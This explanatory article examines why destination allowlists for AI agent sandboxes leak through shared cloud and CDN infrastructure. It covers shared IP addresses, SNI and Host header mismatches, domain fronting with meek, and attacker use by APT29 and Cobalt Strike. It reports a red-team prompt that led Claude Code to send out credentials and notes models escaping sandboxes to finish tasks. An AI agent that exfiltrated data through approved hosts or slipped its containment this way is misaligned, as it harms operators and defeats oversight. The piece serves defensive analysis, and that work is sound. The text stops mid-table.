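# Why destination allowlists for AI agents leak through shared cloud infrastructure

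## What a destination allowlist checks when an agent sends a request

An AI agent is a language model that can run commands, edit files and call web services, often without anyone checking each step. Operators usually run the agent's code in a sandbox, a closed-off environment such as a container or virtual machine, and restrict egress, the network traffic that leaves it. They often do this with a destination allowlist, a list of the hostnames or IP addresses that traffic may reach. Requests to any other destination are refused. A coding agent's list might contain only the site where the company keeps its source code and the registry from which the agent downloads software packages.

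A destination allowlist specifies where an agent may send requests, but the operator is worried about who ends up with the data. Data sent to an approved destination can easily reach someone the operator didn't intend, because cloud services put thousands of customers behind the same addresses, servers and domain names.

### Why operators restrict egress

An agent that can execute code can also use the network, and it can send a private key to a stranger with one command. GitHub's *Security Architecture*, which documents a firewall for agents that run in automated software builds, starts from this observation. The usual trigger is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads. GitHub's examples of such content include a project's README file and a comment on a bug report. Coding agents read both routinely, and on a public project a stranger can write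 the comment.

Agents also do harm without an attacker. *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox just to finish a task. Better models don't solve this problem. Anthropic says they misread situations less often but are also better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

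Credentials, the passwords and access keys that let whoever holds them act as their owner, are also at risk. A stolen key can stay useful long after the agent's session ends. GitHub's firewall leaves the filesystem open, so an agent behind it can read any key that the user running the agent can read, and the egress filter is then the main barrier to sending that key outside. Anthropic recommends keeping credentials out of the sandbox so that they can't be exfiltrated (sent to a party not authorised to have them). This helps, but the agent still needs the source code or documents it is working on, and those may be worth stealing too.

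An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 combined these risks. A researcher on the red team, which attacks its own organisation to test it, emailed an employee asking them to paste a prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but it also asked Claude to read the file containing the employee's cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside server. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

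That figure is the success rate of one well-made prompt, so it doesn't measure how often agents fall for such prompts in general. Anthropic reports that on a public prompt injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. Anthropic says the success rate was much higher here because the defences inside the model use the user's intent as their reference point, and in this case the user had typed the instruction, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. The company adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing.

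Asking a person to approve each action probably would not have helped much either. Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of the permission requests they saw, and in this case the attacker had fooled the user. Anthropic concluded that only controls in the agent's environment could have stopped the attack, namely a filesystem boundary that keeps the credentials file out of the agent's reach and egress controls that block the upload regardless of anyone's intent.

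A destination allowlist stops an agent from uploading data to an attacker's server only if that server is off the list. It does not stop an attacker who can collect the data at an approved destination. Whether an attacker can do that depends on what happens to the request after it leaves the sandbox.

### One request, from the sandbox to the origin server

Suppose the agent sends a file to a website that uses a content delivery network (CDN), a company whose servers around the world answer web requests for many customers' sites. Each customer is a tenant of this shared service. The request travels over HTTPS, which is web traffic encrypted with the TLS protocol.

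The program making the request, the client, starts with a hostname and gets a numerical IP address for it from DNS, the internet's directory of names. A name acquires its address only when DNS returns an answer, and the answer can vary with the client's location or how busy the servers are (Fayed, Bauer and colleagues, 2021, *The Ties that un-Bind*). If the hostname belongs to a CDN's tenant, DNS returns the address of one of the CDN's own machines, an edge server, usually one near the client. The client connects to that address, which every network along the way has to read to deliver the packets.

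The client and the shared server then set up encryption. The server must first present a certificate, the document that proves it is authorized to serve a given hostname. It holds certificates for many tenants, and the hostname that would identify the right one is in the web request. The server can't read that request until encryption is running, and encryption can't start without the certificate. *Unpacking SNI-based SSL and dedicated IP SSL for Amazon CloudFront*, from AWS, which runs the CloudFront CDN, calls this a paradox. Before there was a fix, a server could offer only one default certificate on each address and port.

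With Server Name Indication (SNI), the client puts a hostname in its first TLS message, before encryption begins, so that the server can pick the matching certificate. *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Extensions* (Eastlake, 2011), the internet standard that defines SNI, gives its purpose as secure connections to machines that host several "virtual" servers at one network address. The client supplies the hostname to help the server, and the standard provides no way for anyone on the path between them to verify it.

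The SNI came to be used as a security signal later, and by accident. *Issues and Requirements for Server Name Identification (SNI) Encryption in TLS* (Huitema, 2020) describes how makers of middleboxes, devices that inspect traffic along its path, noticed that they could read the site's name and built filters on it for parental controls, censorship and company firewalls. Filters rely on the SNI partly because few other clues to the site remain. Clients increasingly encrypt their DNS lookups, TLS 1.3 encrypts the server certificates that earlier versions sent with the site's name in the clear, and an address shared by many sites doesn't identify any one of them.

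Once encryption is running, the client sends the web request, which contains the hostname a second time, in the Host header (newer versions of HTTP may use a different field for the same purpose). *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the standard for web requests, describes the Host header as a routing mechanism that lets one server tell apart requests for many hostnames. According to *Measuring CDNs susceptible to Domain Fronting* (Subramani, Perdisci and Skafidas, 2023), a CDN typically uses the SNI to set up the TLS session with the right certificate, and the Host header to determine which tenant's origin server (the customer's own machine, from which the CDN fetches content) should handle the request. Someone watching the network can read only the SNI, because the Host header is encrypted.

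An ordinary browser copies both names from the same web address, so they agree and nobody has to care which one governs. But the agreement is a habit of well-behaved clients. Eastlake tells clients that they should not ask for one name in the handshake and another in the request, and then, on the assumption that some will, makes any server that relies on the two being equal check for itself. Fielding is similarly relaxed about it. A mismatch may be an accident, or normal traffic from a trusted gateway, or an attempt to get around a security filter, and a server may answer it with an error code made for misdirected requests. (Domain fronting, naming an approved host outside the encryption and a different host on the same provider inside it, depends on servers that let the mismatch pass.)

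The tenant's origin server is the last server a request can reach. If the edge server has a stored copy of what the client wants, it replies itself. Otherwise it opens a second connection to the origin and forwards the request, as one would expect with an uploaded file. Fayed and colleagues count up to three separate connections between client and origin when the CDN carries the traffic across its own private network. A filter at the edge of the sandbox is on the first of these connections.

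| Step | What it reveals | Who can read it | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | The hostname the client looked up | The DNS service; also the networks on the path, unless the client encrypts the lookup | The client sets the question, the site's owner or its CDN the answer |
| IP address | The provider's network, often shared by many tenants | Every network on the path | The client, normally by copying the DNS answer |
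| SNI | One hostname | Normally every network on the path | The client |
| Certificate | The hostnames the server can prove it speaks for | Everyone on the path up to TLS 1.2; only the two ends in TLS 1.3 | The server, guided by the SNI |
| Host header | The hostname the request is for | The two ends of the encrypted connection | The client |
| Choice of customer | The tenant whose settings apply | The CDN | The CDN, typically from the Host header |
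| Origin server | The machine that receives the data | The CDN and the tenant | The tenant |

### Why tenants share addresses and servers

This sharing is deliberate, and providers won't phase it out. CDNs once gave each website its own IP address. But IPv4, the older and still dominant kind of address, allows only about four billion in total, and even very large holdings are small compared with the number of websites. Fayed and colleagues, most of whom worked at the CDN company Cloudflare, reported in 2021 that the company had 1.7 million IPv4 addresses. Giving each site its own address also means that a change to the site's service level or location may require a new address, which is slow and expensive. Once servers could use the Host header and SNI to tell sites apart, CDNs largely stopped needing separate addresses. By 2017 more than 99% of TLS connections to major CDNs carried an SNI,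 so CDNs could rely on it.

Cost keeps most CloudFront customers on shared IP addresses. According to AWS's *Choose how CloudFront serves HTTPS requests*, CloudFront by default identifies the customer from the SNI and does not reserve the address for that customer. A dedicated address costs extra each month, and AWS presents it as a way to serve people whose software is too old to send an SNI. Few customers buy one, and by AWS's count over 98% of the certificates on CloudFront rely on SNI.

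Providers share front-end servers for the same economic reason, since a server that can answer for any tenant doesn't sit idle when one tenant has little traffic. Many cloud platforms go further and offer a service to all their customers under a single hostname, telling them apart only by the path in the web address or the key sent with the request. The other tenants matter for an allowlist because CDNs and cloud platforms sell to the public, so an attacker can usually open an account on the same infrastructure as a respectable site.

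### Three kinds of filter

An IP address filter compares each packet's destination address with a list of addresses. It takes little computation, works for any protocol, and relies on the one item in the table that a client can't falsify without sending its traffic somewhere else. The filter is coarse, though. Huitema remarks that on a cloud platform or CDN, identifying the owner of an address reveals little, because the address block belongs to the provider, which hosts many organisations.

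Filtering by hostname without decryption is finer-grained and comes in two designs. In one, a firewall reads hostnames from passing traffic. AWS Network Firewall takes the hostname from the SNI for HTTPS and from the Host header for unencrypted traffic. It checks that hostname against its domain lists without looking at the IP address or doing its own DNS lookup, so the decision depends on a hostname the client supplied. A more recent version of the AWS documentation adds an option to match the domain that DNS resolved to the destination address, which ties the hostname to something the client did not supply.

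The other design is a CONNECT proxy. The client sends the proxy a hostname, and the proxy opens a tunnel to that host and relays the encrypted traffic. Because the proxy makes the outbound connection, it can look up the address itself, which ensures that the address matches the hostname. It can't read anything inside the encrypted tunnel, including the Host header. GitHub uses a proxy of this general type by default and gives fair reasons for it. The operator doesn't have to change the agent's software, and the traffic stays encrypted from end to end.

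To read more than that, an operator needs TLS interception, in which a proxy that the client has been set to trust decrypts the traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again. The filter can then compare the Host header with the SNI and refuse a mismatch. It can also check the full web address, so an operator could approve one organisation's pages on a shared site and refuse everyone else's. GitHub offers this as an option and acknowledges the drawbacks. Programs that accept only preset certificates stop working, the proxy handles every request and response unencrypted, and an attacker could steal the new signing key (GitHub makes a fresh one for each session and limits its certificate to a day).

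Even a filter that decrypts traffic can inspect only the request. The request doesn't show which origin server the tenant chose, which is stored in the CDN's settings, or who owns an access key, which is stored in the provider's customer records. Passing a filter therefore establishes the final recipient, the party whose server or account ends up holding the data, only under certain conditions. For an IP filter, one tenant must have sole use of the address. For a hostname filter, the name inside the encryption must match the name outside, and the host must belong to a single customer or at least keep its customers' data where the operator expects. A decrypting filter must be able to recognise the account as well as the address.

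## IP allowlists and addresses shared by many websites

Very few websites have an IP address to themselves. *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services*, by Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues, examines public DNS records for domains ending in .com, .net and .org. In February 2025, only 0.2% of these domains had an address that no other domain in the set used. The proportion was higher for popular domains, at 9% of the top million and 19% of the top hundred.

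### How many sites one address can serve

Squarespace, which builds and hosts websites, had the most live websites on a single address, with 9,780,432 domains. A few addresses carry more domains, but most of those are parked, meaning registered but unused. Squarespace's domains are unevenly spread, and its median address has only three. Habib and colleagues found many addresses with thousands of domains each at Amazon, Cloudflare and Google Cloud, which all sell CDN services. Those addresses probably matter more for an agent's allowlist than Squarespace's largest one, because an operator is more likely to approve a software service behind one of those three providers than a shop hosted on Squarespace.

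One of the four authors works at Cloudflare, which has fought IP blocking in court and so has an interest in the result. An earlier university study, *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (Hoang, Niaki and colleagues, 2020), supports the same conclusion. The researchers looked up 8.6 million domains every day for two weeks in 2019, from nine countries. They found that 20% of domains shared an IPv4 address with more than 1,000 others, compared with 6% in a 2007 study, and that 17.5% had their own address. The 17.5% isn't comparable with the 0.2% above, because the domains came from lists of popular sites.

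They also found that 70.5% of the IPv4 addresses served just one domain. Most websites still share an address with others, because they are concentrated on a small number of addresses. An operator writing an allowlist starts from websites rather than addresses, so each address they allow is likely to serve other sites too.

The provider decides how many websites share an address. Fayed and colleagues changed Cloudflare's DNS in six locations so that it answered each lookup with an address picked at random from a pool, regardless of the hostname. The pool, which served more than 20 million hostnames, had 4,096 addresses from July 2020 and 256 from January 2021. From June 2021, one mid-sized data centre served all of the hostnames from a single address. None of the usual performance measures changed.

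### What a rule for one address admits

A rule that allows an IP address allows every hostname served from it, even if the operator wanted only one. For the busiest Squarespace address, the rule admits 9,780,431 additional domains. Nearly all of them are harmless, but an attacker needs only one of them.

Cloudflare's random address pool can make an IP allowlist both too broad and unreliable. Suppose an operator looks up one approved hostname while the pool has 256 addresses, and adds the resulting address to the firewall's allowlist. Any of the 20 million hostnames can resolve to that address, so the rule admits them all. But each time the agent makes a fresh lookup, it has only a 1 in 256 chance of getting the admitted address, and otherwise the firewall blocks the approved site. With 4,096 addresses, the chance is 1 in 4,096. The operator can stop the outages by admitting the whole pool,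 which lets in no additional hostnames because the original rule already admitted them all. When the pool shrinks to one address, every lookup returns the admitted address and the outages stop, but the rule still admits all 20 million hostnames.

Most websites don't change addresses this often. In *Domain Name Encryption Is Not Enough* (2021), 80% of the websites studied had their main domain on addresses that stayed the same. An IP allowlist may therefore work for months without trouble, but it still allows connections to other websites that share the listed addresses.

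### What happened when states filtered by address

Allowlists that admit too much leave little public evidence, because nobody complains when a connection succeeds. The problem is better documented for blocklists that filter by IP address. In August 2022, an Austrian court ordered internet providers to block 11 Cloudflare addresses to stop 14 websites accused of copyright infringement. Thousands of other sites became unreachable in Austria over two days, according to Cloudflare's *The unintended consequences of blocking IP addresses* (2022).

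Russia did this on a much larger scale. Cloudflare cites a review by the European Information Society Institute, a Slovak nonprofit, which counted about 6.5 million blocked internet resources in Russia in June 2017 and concluded that 97% were collateral damage. In April 2018 the Russian regulator blocked millions of Amazon's and Google's addresses to try to stop the messaging app Telegram, which had moved onto their clouds. Unrelated services went down, while Telegram stayed largely available. The regulator lifted the ban in 2020. That year the European Court of Human Rights ruled for the owner of a website that Russia had blocked only because it shared an address with a banned one, and called the block an arbitrary interference with the owner's rights.

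The best-measured case is in Spain, where a Barcelona commercial court ordered internet providers in December 2024 to block addresses linked to pirated football streams during matches. The football league LaLiga and a Telefónica company that broadcasts the matches had asked for the order. The blocks began in February 2025, and LaLiga's president reportedly said they covered around 3,000 addresses each weekend.

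OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* covers January to June 2026. OONI is a nonprofit that measures censorship through an app that volunteers run on their own connections. Its main test for a blocked address was whether more than 90% of connection attempts from a Spanish network failed within an hour while fewer than 1% failed from Frankfurt. OONI then looked up 9.2 million domains to find which ones led to the blocked addresses. The blocks affected 554,507 of them, about 6%, at some point. During most matches, blocking 4 to 20 addresses on a network affected more than 400,000 domains in an hour, or at least 20,000 per address on average. Besides pirate sites, the affected domains included those of Amnesty International chapters, the Australian Senate and a registry from which developers download infrastructure software.

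The damage depended heavily on how a provider assigns addresses. Cloudflare's main network had 30% of the affected addresses and 90% of the affected domains, while Amazon's main network had 58% of the addresses and 2% of the domains. OONI explains that Cloudflare puts many customers behind a small pool of addresses, while Amazon mostly rents out servers and other resources that come with their own. Amazon addresses can still be unsafe to approve, depending on which Amazon product the site uses. Habib and colleagues found that four of the ten most crowded live addresses were Amazon's.

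OONI's count of half a million domains has weaknesses. OONI started its DNS lookups only in May, so for the earlier months it had to assume that domains were already at the addresses where it later found them. The count also includes domains that had some addresses blocked but may still have been reachable at others. But OONI could detect blocking only at addresses that volunteers happened to test, and it thinks the true total is higher. Van der Sar reports in *Spain's Constitutional Court Won't Hear Challenge to LaLiga's Piracy IP Blocks* that Cloudflare paid for part of the research, and that LaLiga disputes the method and denies that its blocks are indiscriminate. Even so, the error would have to be enormous for the true number to be only a handful.

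The blocks continue. *¿Tienes problemas de conexión cuando hay partido?* (Camiña, 2026) reported in September that they had resumed with the new season, and in November they cut off the customer support forum of Movistar, Telefónica's own internet service. On 27 November 2026, Spain's Constitutional Court declined to hear an appeal by RootedCON, a Spanish cybersecurity association, because it saw no special constitutional significance in the case. It didn't rule on whether the blocks are lawful. ADSLZone's *El Constitucional se pronuncia sobre los bloqueos de LaLiga* (2026) reports that the court also turned down Cloudflare's appeal.

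### Why blocklists and allowlists fail in the same way

When a court blocks an IP address to stop one pirate site, it also blocks every other site at that address. Allowlists have the same problem, because an operator who admits an address so that an agent can reach one software registry also admits every other site there. If an operator had allowlisted the 4 to 20 addresses blocked on a Spanish match day, the agent could have reached the same 400,000 domains.

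People notice overblocking sooner than overadmission because it breaks things for users, who then phone their internet provider. Overadmission lets the agent's work continue as normal until someone exploits the gap. An operator therefore can't treat a lack of reported problems as evidence that the allowlist is tight.

Neither mistake is inevitable. Hoang and colleagues checked several popular IP blocklists and found little collateral damage, because the maintainers had mostly listed addresses tied to a single domain. The size of the error depends on which addresses go into the rules, and an operator whose approved services sit behind a CDN has little choice over which addresses to include.

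### Agent firewalls that turn names into addresses

Some agent sandboxes use IP allowlists. Anthropic publishes a reference development container for Claude Code, a ready-made environment in which the agent can run, with a firewall script. Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem* describes the script as a filter at the IP layer. Its allowlist includes Anthropic's API, a package registry, GitHub, and services for logging and editor updates. Formal objects that such a filter can't stop an agent from sending credentials out through an approved service that accepts uploads. Formal has a commercial interest in this objection because it sells a product that inspects requests, but it's right that an IP filter doesn't check what requests contain.

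People write these lists as hostnames, and an IP filter needs addresses, so something has to translate. The simplest way is to look up each name when the rules go in and trust the answers from then on. Tensorlake's *Updating egress policies on running sandboxes*, from a company that runs sandboxes for agents, says that plenty of products do this and that it works for services with stable addresses. (Vercel, another sandbox provider, filters by hostname because Vercel considers addresses too widely shared to tell sites apart.)

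With other services, the translation from names to addresses goes out of date. When a CDN moves an approved site to a new address, the firewall blocks it. If the operator also has a list of forbidden names, the failure is worse, because a forbidden site that moves to a new address becomes reachable.

The old address also stays in the firewall's allowlist, and somebody else may now be using it. Tensorlake says an address may serve fifty hostnames today and a different fifty tomorrow. Addresses also pass from one company to another. Researchers who studied Italy's anti-piracy blocks told a meeting of the IETF, the internet's standards body, that 250 of the 10,918 blocked addresses had gone to different companies after the block, leaving those companies with leased addresses that didn't work in Italy. If the address were on an allowlist instead, the agent would be allowed to send data to the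 new company.

A domain's owner can also cause this problem deliberately by changing the domain's DNS answers after a firewall checks the name but before the client connects. A name that looked harmless when checked can then lead to a machine inside the operator's own network.

Tensorlake's remedy was to check the hostname for every connection instead of treating a DNS answer as a fixed setting. The firewall runs on the host machine, outside the sandbox, so the agent can't alter it. If a policy contains a hostname, the firewall redirects all of the sandbox's TCP connections (the kind that carry most web traffic) to a proxy. The proxy reads the hostname from the SNI, or from the Host header if the request is unencrypted, and compares it with the policy. It then looks up the name itself, caching answers for tens of seconds, and checks the answers against internal address ranges and forbidden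 destinations. It connects to a current address from that lookup, never to the one the agent picked, and refuses the connection if no answer is acceptable.

This solves the problem of stale addresses and stops an agent from stating an approved name while connecting to an unrelated server. Tensorlake says it also addresses domain fronting, but this is only partly true. The company chose not to decrypt traffic, so its proxy can't detect when the SNI and the encrypted Host header differ, and whether such a request gets through still depends on the CDN.

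Traffic without a readable hostname, such as UDP, needs a different method. The proxy intercepts the agent's DNS lookups and, for approved names, allows traffic to the returned addresses for as long as the DNS answer remains valid. Tensorlake's addition of an expiry date improves on trusting an address forever, but any rule based on an address also allows traffic to the other websites that share it until the rule expires.

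### Where IP rules work

An IP rule works well when the address belongs to one service and stays with it, as with a company's own database server or a supplier's system with a dedicated address. Such systems often don't use web protocols, so a filter may have no hostname to read, which is why Vercel keeps IP rules as a fallback. IP rules are also simpler to run. In Tensorlake's design, the operating system's kernel enforces a policy that contains only addresses directly, without a proxy.

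Cloudflare points out that nobody can establish from outside that an address is dedicated, because that would mean checking every name in the DNS, from everywhere, at every moment. In the company's 2022 data, 7.1 million of about 16 million addresses had only one name, but it couldn't tell whether those addresses also served names missing from the data. The operator therefore needs the provider to confirm that an address is dedicated and to say when it no longer is.

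Private ranges, which are blocks of addresses reserved for use inside organisations, are easier to allowlist by address because the operator's own network staff decide which machine gets which address. Here the address can be better evidence of the destination than the hostname, since an outsider can point a public domain at an internal address but can't reassign the address. Tensorlake's proxy, for example, refuses connections to internal destinations unless the operator has explicitly listed the address or its range, even if the hostname is approved. These destinations include the metadata service from which a cloud machine can fetch its own credentials.

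Even a dedicated address identifies only the company or team that runs the service. For an internal database, that is usually all the operator needs to know. But if the service lets the public open accounts and upload files, the data can still end up with a stranger. This also applies to a cloud service that the operator reaches through a private endpoint, which is an address inside the operator's own network.

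## The meek transport, used against censors and inside company networks

Unlike an IP filter, a filter that reads hostnames can tell apart sites that share an address. But the client supplies the hostname, and the shared server may use a different one to route the request. Domain fronting exploits that difference. Much of what is publicly known about how it works, what it costs and attempts to stop it comes from anti-censorship software, particularly a tool called meek.

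### One hostname outside the encryption, another inside

*Blocking-resistant communication through domain fronting* (Fifield, Lan and colleagues, 2015) describes the technique as a way around state censorship. In a fronted request, the DNS lookup and the SNI contain the hostname of a site the censor permits, while the encrypted Host header contains the hostname of a forbidden site on the same provider.

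The provider's edge server answers with the permitted site's certificate, so the connection looks normal from outside. The server then follows the Host header, as usual, and fetches the content from the forbidden site's origin server. The permitted site receives nothing, so its owner may not know that the site's name was used.

Fronting needs a shared server that doesn't compare the two hostnames. A CDN forwards requests only to its own customers, so anyone who wants to receive fronted traffic must also have an account with the provider or use the service of someone who does. Fronting doesn't break any encryption, and Fifield and colleagues point out that it needs no special cooperation from the networks in between.

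### How meek carried Tor traffic

On its own, fronting reaches only sites that share a provider with the permitted one. meek extended it to the rest of the internet by making one of those sites a relay. David Fifield, meek's main developer, wrote it for Tor, which passes traffic through several volunteer-run relays, each of which knows only the machine before it and the one after. Censors block the relays on Tor's public list, so Tor also has unlisted entry relays called bridges. meek is a pluggable transport, Tor's name for an add-on that disguises the traffic between a user and a bridge.

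The meek program on the user's computer splits Tor's encrypted data into pieces of up to a few kilobytes and puts each piece in the body of a fronted web request. The CDN decrypts each request and forwards it, as it would for any tenant, to a meek server at the bridge. That server extracts the pieces, reassembles the stream and passes it to the Tor relay, which sends it through the network towards the site the user asked for.

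In the version of HTTP that meek used, a server can send data only in reply to a request. The meek server therefore holds data for the user until the user's next request arrives, then puts it in the response. A user who is only reading has nothing to send, so the client sends empty requests at intervals to let the server reply. Each request includes a random identifier, which the server uses to match the request to a user.

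meek also passed its requests through a copy of a real web browser. Programs differ in how they open a TLS connection, and these differences form a fingerprint that a censor can recognise even though the contents are encrypted. China's national firewall was already detecting Tor by its fingerprint in 2011.

This design hides the final recipient from both the CDN and any network between the user and the CDN. The network can read only the permitted site's name. The CDN can read the name of the tenant that runs the bridge but not the Tor traffic inside the request, so it couldn't learn which site the user reached even from its customer records.

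### Users, traffic and cost

Fifield and colleagues report several months of experience with fronting in Tor and two other anti-censorship tools, Lantern and Psiphon. Together, the three tools connected thousands of users a day and transferred many terabytes a month. The research group included people who worked on all three tools, so it had good access to the data and a stake in the result.

Tor's browser first included meek in a stable release in October 2014, and the estimated number of Tor users connecting through meek at any moment rose from 50 to 500 within a week. It reached 6,000 in the spring of 2015, after Fifield fixed a fault that had been slowing one of the three cloud services meek used, and was about 10,000 by March 2016.

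*Summary of meek's costs, April 2015* (2015) reports total CDN fees of $7,085.04 up to that point, excluding Microsoft's Azure, which a grant covered. *Summary of meek's costs, March 2016* (2016) reports $2,479.26 for that month alone, or about 25 cents per simultaneous user. Google's service carried 6,114 gigabytes of that month's traffic, and Google charged $733.72 for the data and $345.77 for server time.

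These bills were a burden for a small project. From May 2015, Fifield slowed the service on Google and Amazon to limit the bills, when nobody had yet reported a censor trying to block it. The same prices are trivial for a thief. At Google's rate of 12 cents a gigabyte, sending out a company's entire source code would probably cost less than a dollar.

### What it costs a censor to block fronting

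Many anti-censorship tools depend on keeping their proxies' addresses secret. Domain fronting works even if the censor knows which CDN carries the traffic, which hostname appears on the outside and where the bridge is, because the censor still can't tell fronted requests from ordinary requests to the same site. Fifield and colleagues conclude that the censor must either let the circumvention traffic through or block the permitted domain entirely, causing serious collateral damage. Since users can switch to another permitted domain on the same provider, the censor may have to block the whole provider to stop them for good.

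This argument depends on how much collateral damage censors will accept, and their behaviour only partly supports it. In June 2014 China blocked all of Google's services, including the only cloud service that meek then used. meek had hardly any users yet, so it almost certainly wasn't the reason. But Fifield had believed that blocking all of Google would do too much damage for any censor to keep it up for long, and China kept it up. Russia likewise accepted a great deal of damage in 2018 when it blocked Amazon's and Google's addresses to stop Telegram.

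Other evidence supports the argument. In January 2016 China's firewall blocked the address of one server in Azure's CDN, which made thousands of unrelated hostnames unreachable. The block ended after about four days, when the server's address changed. As of the end of 2017, Fifield knew of no other case. In October 2017, around a Communist Party congress, users in China reported disruption to several other circumvention tools, but meek kept working and its number of users there roughly doubled.

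*Threat modeling and circumvention of Internet censorship*, a doctoral thesis from Berkeley, recommends describing a censor by its priorities and limited resources as well as its technical abilities. This approach fits China's record better than a fixed rule about what is too big to block, because China was willing to lose Google yet put up with meek on other providers for years.

The argument also depends on the provider's cooperation. Unlike the censor, a CDN can refuse requests whose two hostnames differ without blocking any customer's site, as Google and Amazon did in 2018.

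### Recognising meek by its traffic

A censor that could identify fronted connections could block them without blocking anything else. Encryption hides the Host header but leaves the size, number and timing of packets visible. Dixon, Ristenpart and Shrimpton (2016) explain in *Network Traffic Obfuscation and Automated Internet Censorship* that meek's regular empty requests may stand out as an unusually large number of messages from the user's side.

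Wang, Dyer and colleagues had tested this in 2015 in *Seeing through Network-Protocol Obfuscation*. They recorded meek traffic by having a browser visit websites over Tor, and trained decision trees on the recordings. A decision tree classifies a connection by checking a short series of numbers against thresholds. These trees examined the lengths of the first 30 packets in each connection, how random their contents looked and what proportion of them acknowledged earlier packets. To measure false alarms, the researchers ran the trees on about 14 million connections from their university's network, which they assumed contained no meek traffic.

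The trees detected 98% of meek connections. They wrongly flagged 0.02% of the innocent connections as meek over Amazon, and 0.006% as meek over Google.

Those averages combine networks with very different false-alarm rates. Of the 842 false alarms for the Google version, 837 came from the network of two academic departments, the closest match in the data to a company office. The false-alarm rates there were 0.17% for Amazon and 0.07% for Google. The Amazon detector alone raised about 48 false alarms an hour over 43 hours, most of them at a weekend.

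Even a detector with a low false-alarm rate is unreliable when the traffic it looks for is rare. Wang and colleagues imagine a censor that runs detectors for five anti-censorship tools at once, with a combined false-alarm rate of about 1%, in a country where one connection in a billion uses such a tool. Only about one in 10 million flagged connections would actually be using one. With the Google detector's false-alarm rate of 0.006%, the figure improves to about one in 60,000, which is still a poor basis for blocking.

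China's firewall checks suspected Tor relays with a second test, in which it connects to the suspect address to see whether it responds like a relay. This test is little help against meek because the address belongs to a CDN.

The classifiers were also less accurate when the researchers trained them on one combination of operating system and network and tested them on another. In the worst case, the average detection rate for the five tools fell to 52%. With a different pairing of training and test conditions, the false-alarm rate rose to 12%. The researchers also expected simple updates to the tools to defeat most of their detectors.

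In his mailing-list post *Seeing through Network-Protocol Obfuscation*, Philipp Winter questioned whether the campus data supported the paper's conclusions. One set of recordings dated from 2010, and Winter expected a whole country's traffic to include more file sharing and popular local sites that might be missing from a college's. Dyer (2015), replying in the same thread, confirmed the dates and cited the size of the collection, which doesn't settle whether the data are representative. The objection matters less for a company, whose network probably resembles a university department's more than a country's.

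Later studies report higher accuracy. *Darknet Traffic Analysis* (2023), a review of the field, lists several results around 99%, including an identification rate of 99.4% for a meek detector from 2018. To judge whether it could use such a detector, a censor or a company would also need the false-alarm rate on real traffic.

The firewalls that did block meek used a simpler method. In 2016 Tor users reported that two commercial products blocked connections that combined a hostname meek normally showed on the outside with the TLS fingerprint of the browser version it imitated. Blocking either feature by itself would have cut off many ordinary users, but few of their connections had both. The rule was easy to apply, though it stopped working once either feature changed. Kazakhstan reportedly blocked meek across the country from October 2016 or earlier.

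### What is left of meek in 2026

meek is still part of Tor Browser, in a smaller form. Tor Project's *meek-azure to meek rename* announced that the built-in option would lose Microsoft's name during the test releases of version 15.0. On 26 March 2026 Wilkes (2026), who works on the browser, removed the leftover code that converted the old name to the new one.

meek once ran on three of the largest cloud providers and now has much less to fall back on. *Question about new built in meek-azure bridge*, a post on Tor's forum from the summer of 2025, asks why the browser has only one built-in meek bridge when other transports have several. That question followed a failure. According to Jonah (2025), in *Anti-censorship team meeting notes, 2025-06-26*, Tor's developers were investigating why meek had stopped working in China.

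### APT29 inside company networks

Attackers inside a company's network use fronting for the same reason as people behind a national firewall. *APT29 Domain Fronting With TOR* (Dunwoody, 2017), published by the security company Mandiant, reported that APT29 had been using the technique for at least two years. Mandiant attributes this hacking group to the Russian state. The group installed Tor and meek on computers it had already broken into. This gave it an encrypted tunnel for controlling them remotely, while the victim's network monitoring showed connections to Google.

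APT29 adopted fronting long before most defenders had heard of it. Dunwoody notes that the group had to develop very little itself because anyone could download meek for free, and that publicly available tools make an attack harder to trace to the attackers.

The group used the meek server that Fifield ran for the public rather than opening its own account with Google. In May 2016 Google suspended the project for breaking its terms of service, and Fifield heard only a month later, through an unofficial channel, that malware was the cause. An investigator who had persuaded Google to name the tenant would have found Fifield, a researcher at Berkeley who knew nothing about the break-ins.

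Dunwoody says that detecting this activity on the network requires visibility into TLS connections and good signatures. Against a group this capable, Dunwoody also considers it vital to monitor the computers themselves for signs such as a new program that restarts with the machine or an intruder moving between machines. A company can do this because it owns the computers. MITRE's *meek* (2018), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' tools and methods, still listed APT29 as a user of meek when last revised in April 2025.

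### Cobalt Strike beacons

Attackers can use domain fronting without meek or Tor. Cobalt Strike is a commercial product that simulates attacks to test a company's defences, but criminals and state hackers use it too, often in pirated copies. It places a program called a beacon on the target's computer. The beacon contacts the attacker's server for instructions, and the attacker can set it to do this through domain fronting.

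Subramani and colleagues report that about 3.5% of beacons had this setting, citing *Finding Beacons in the Dark*, BlackBerry's (2021) book on locating Cobalt Strike servers. The percentage can therefore cover only beacons that researchers collected.

*Mining data from Cobalt Strike beacons* (Hu, 2022) describes 128,340 beacons that Hu's team at the security company NCC Group collected from more than 24,000 servers between 2018 and 2022. The team searched the internet for the servers and downloaded beacons from them, so the data leaves out properly hidden servers. If BlackBerry's collection has the same gap, 3.5% may be too low, because an attacker careful enough to use fronting is probably also careful about hiding the server. On the other hand, a beacon's settings don't show that the fronted connection worked, and some beacons belong to legitimate security tests.

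In a case from September 2021, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, found beacons that appeared to be contacting a Myanmar government news site while their traffic went to the attackers' server. Talos thinks the attackers were probably testing the arrangement before using it.

A company that finds such a beacon faces a milder version of the censor's choice, at least where staff can browse the web freely. Subramani and colleagues describe a network operator who discovers malware hiding behind several popular domains. Blocking those domains also blocks legitimate traffic, and blocking every address of the CDN blocks much more. The malware may then switch to a domain on another provider.

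### What changes when the client is an AI agent

| | What it can see | What it can block | What it can install on the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censor | Addresses, SNI and traffic patterns across a country | Any site or provider, at a cost to the public and to businesses | Usually nothing |
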